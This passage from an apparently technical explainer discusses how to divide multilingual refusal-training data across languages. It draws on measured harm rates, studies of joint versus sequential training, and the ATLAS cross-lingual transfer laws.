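| None beyond Meta's | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| English only | 7.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Six languages, multilingual chat data | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Six languages, English chat data | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

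With English chat data, the average rate across all nine languages fell by 75%. The paper credits both multilingual versions with this same reduction in the six training languages, but its results for individual languages give reductions of only 57% and 67%. The improvement in the held-out languages is encouraging, but the multilingual runs included more training than the English-only run.

English chat data worked better than chat data in all six languages. Dunca and colleagues suspect the cause was poor machine translation, which sometimes produced nonsense in the languages with less text. A developer can therefore do worse by paying for bad translations than by using good English data.

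The rates were low even before training, especially in Swahili (0.5%) and Amharic (0.4%). These two figures are probably too low, because the judge was inaccurate in both languages. The test also used samples of only 100 prompts per language, so a few answers could change a rate considerably.

No run trained on all six languages at once, so the experiment does not show whether training on them in sequence is better or worse. In the better multilingual version, Spanish and English still had the most failures. If the researchers trained on the languages in the order they list them, these two came first, and later training may have weakened the model's safety in them. But the judge works best in English, so it may have caught a larger share of the harmful answers there.

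Studies of other tasks favor joint training. For question answering, Ahuja and colleagues got better results by training on English, translated and handwritten data together than by using them in sequence. In *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models* (2022), Moniz, Patra and Gormley compared ways of spending a fixed annotation budget on text classification, sequence tagging and grammatical parsing. One model trained jointly on several languages did substantially better than separate models with equal shares of the budget, and it also beat a model trained only on a high-resource language. Neither study measured refusals, which later training can damage more easily than grammatical parsing.

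### Transfer laws from pre-training

Research on pre-training shows what it takes to measure transfer between many languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs to study how text in one language affects a model's ability to predict text in another. They express the effective amount of data for a target language as

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_{\text{target}}) + \sum_i \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}}).$$

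Here each *D* is an amount of text, and the weights *τ* measure transfer (they are unrelated to the sampling temperature above). The function *S* reduces the value of text that the model has seen in an earlier pass. Apart from this discount, the formula has the same form as the effective dose *d<sub>l</sub>*.

When Longpre and colleagues gave all the other languages a single transfer weight, the formula explained 66% of the variation in results for new mixtures of languages. It explained 82% when they gave three important languages separate weights. A developer who treats all non-English data as interchangeable would lose the information that separate weights capture.

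They also estimated transfer between 38 languages, measuring 80 pairs directly and inferring the rest. In the main comparison of 30 languages, English was among the five most helpful training languages for 19 of them. Languages that share a script helped each other more on average. But transfer in one direction did not predict transfer in the other, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. Similarly, in RefusEU, English data protected Latvian speakers far better than Latvian data protected English speakers. A developer therefore can't assume that *t<sub>kl</sub>* equals *t<sub>lk</sub>*.

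Positive transfer can also reduce the data needed for each additional language. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model covering four times as many languages needs 2.74 times as much text in total to perform equally well in each, or 32% less per language. The model also has to be about 1.4 times as large, because the languages share its limited capacity.

None of these numbers should be used to set a safety budget, because they describe how well a model predicts ordinary text after training on billions of words, whereas a few hundred refusal examples may only extend a behavior the model already has. How well refusals transfer also depends on earlier safety training and on the training method, neither of which is a factor in pre-training from scratch.

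Measuring every transfer value for safety would be expensive, because twelve languages have 132 of them, plus a floor and a speed of improvement for each language. A developer can avoid most of this work by estimating *V<sub>k</sub>* directly. To do this, the developer adds a batch of examples in one language to the current mixture, trains again and measures how much the weighted harm falls per dollar spent. Moniz and colleagues automated a related idea by using active learning to direct the annotation budget toward languages where the model's predictions are less certain.

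Such a pilot can detect large mistakes. In the invented example, adding 500 weak-language examples to the English-only mixture would lower the harm rate in that language by about 14 points, far more than the usual variation between training runs. Near the best division, moving 100 examples into the weak language would change the mean harm rate by only about 0.02 points, too little for any practical test to detect. The exact division matters little there, because any division with 800 to 1,300 examples in the weak language, and the rest split evenly between the other two, comes within 0.3 points of the lowest possible mean.
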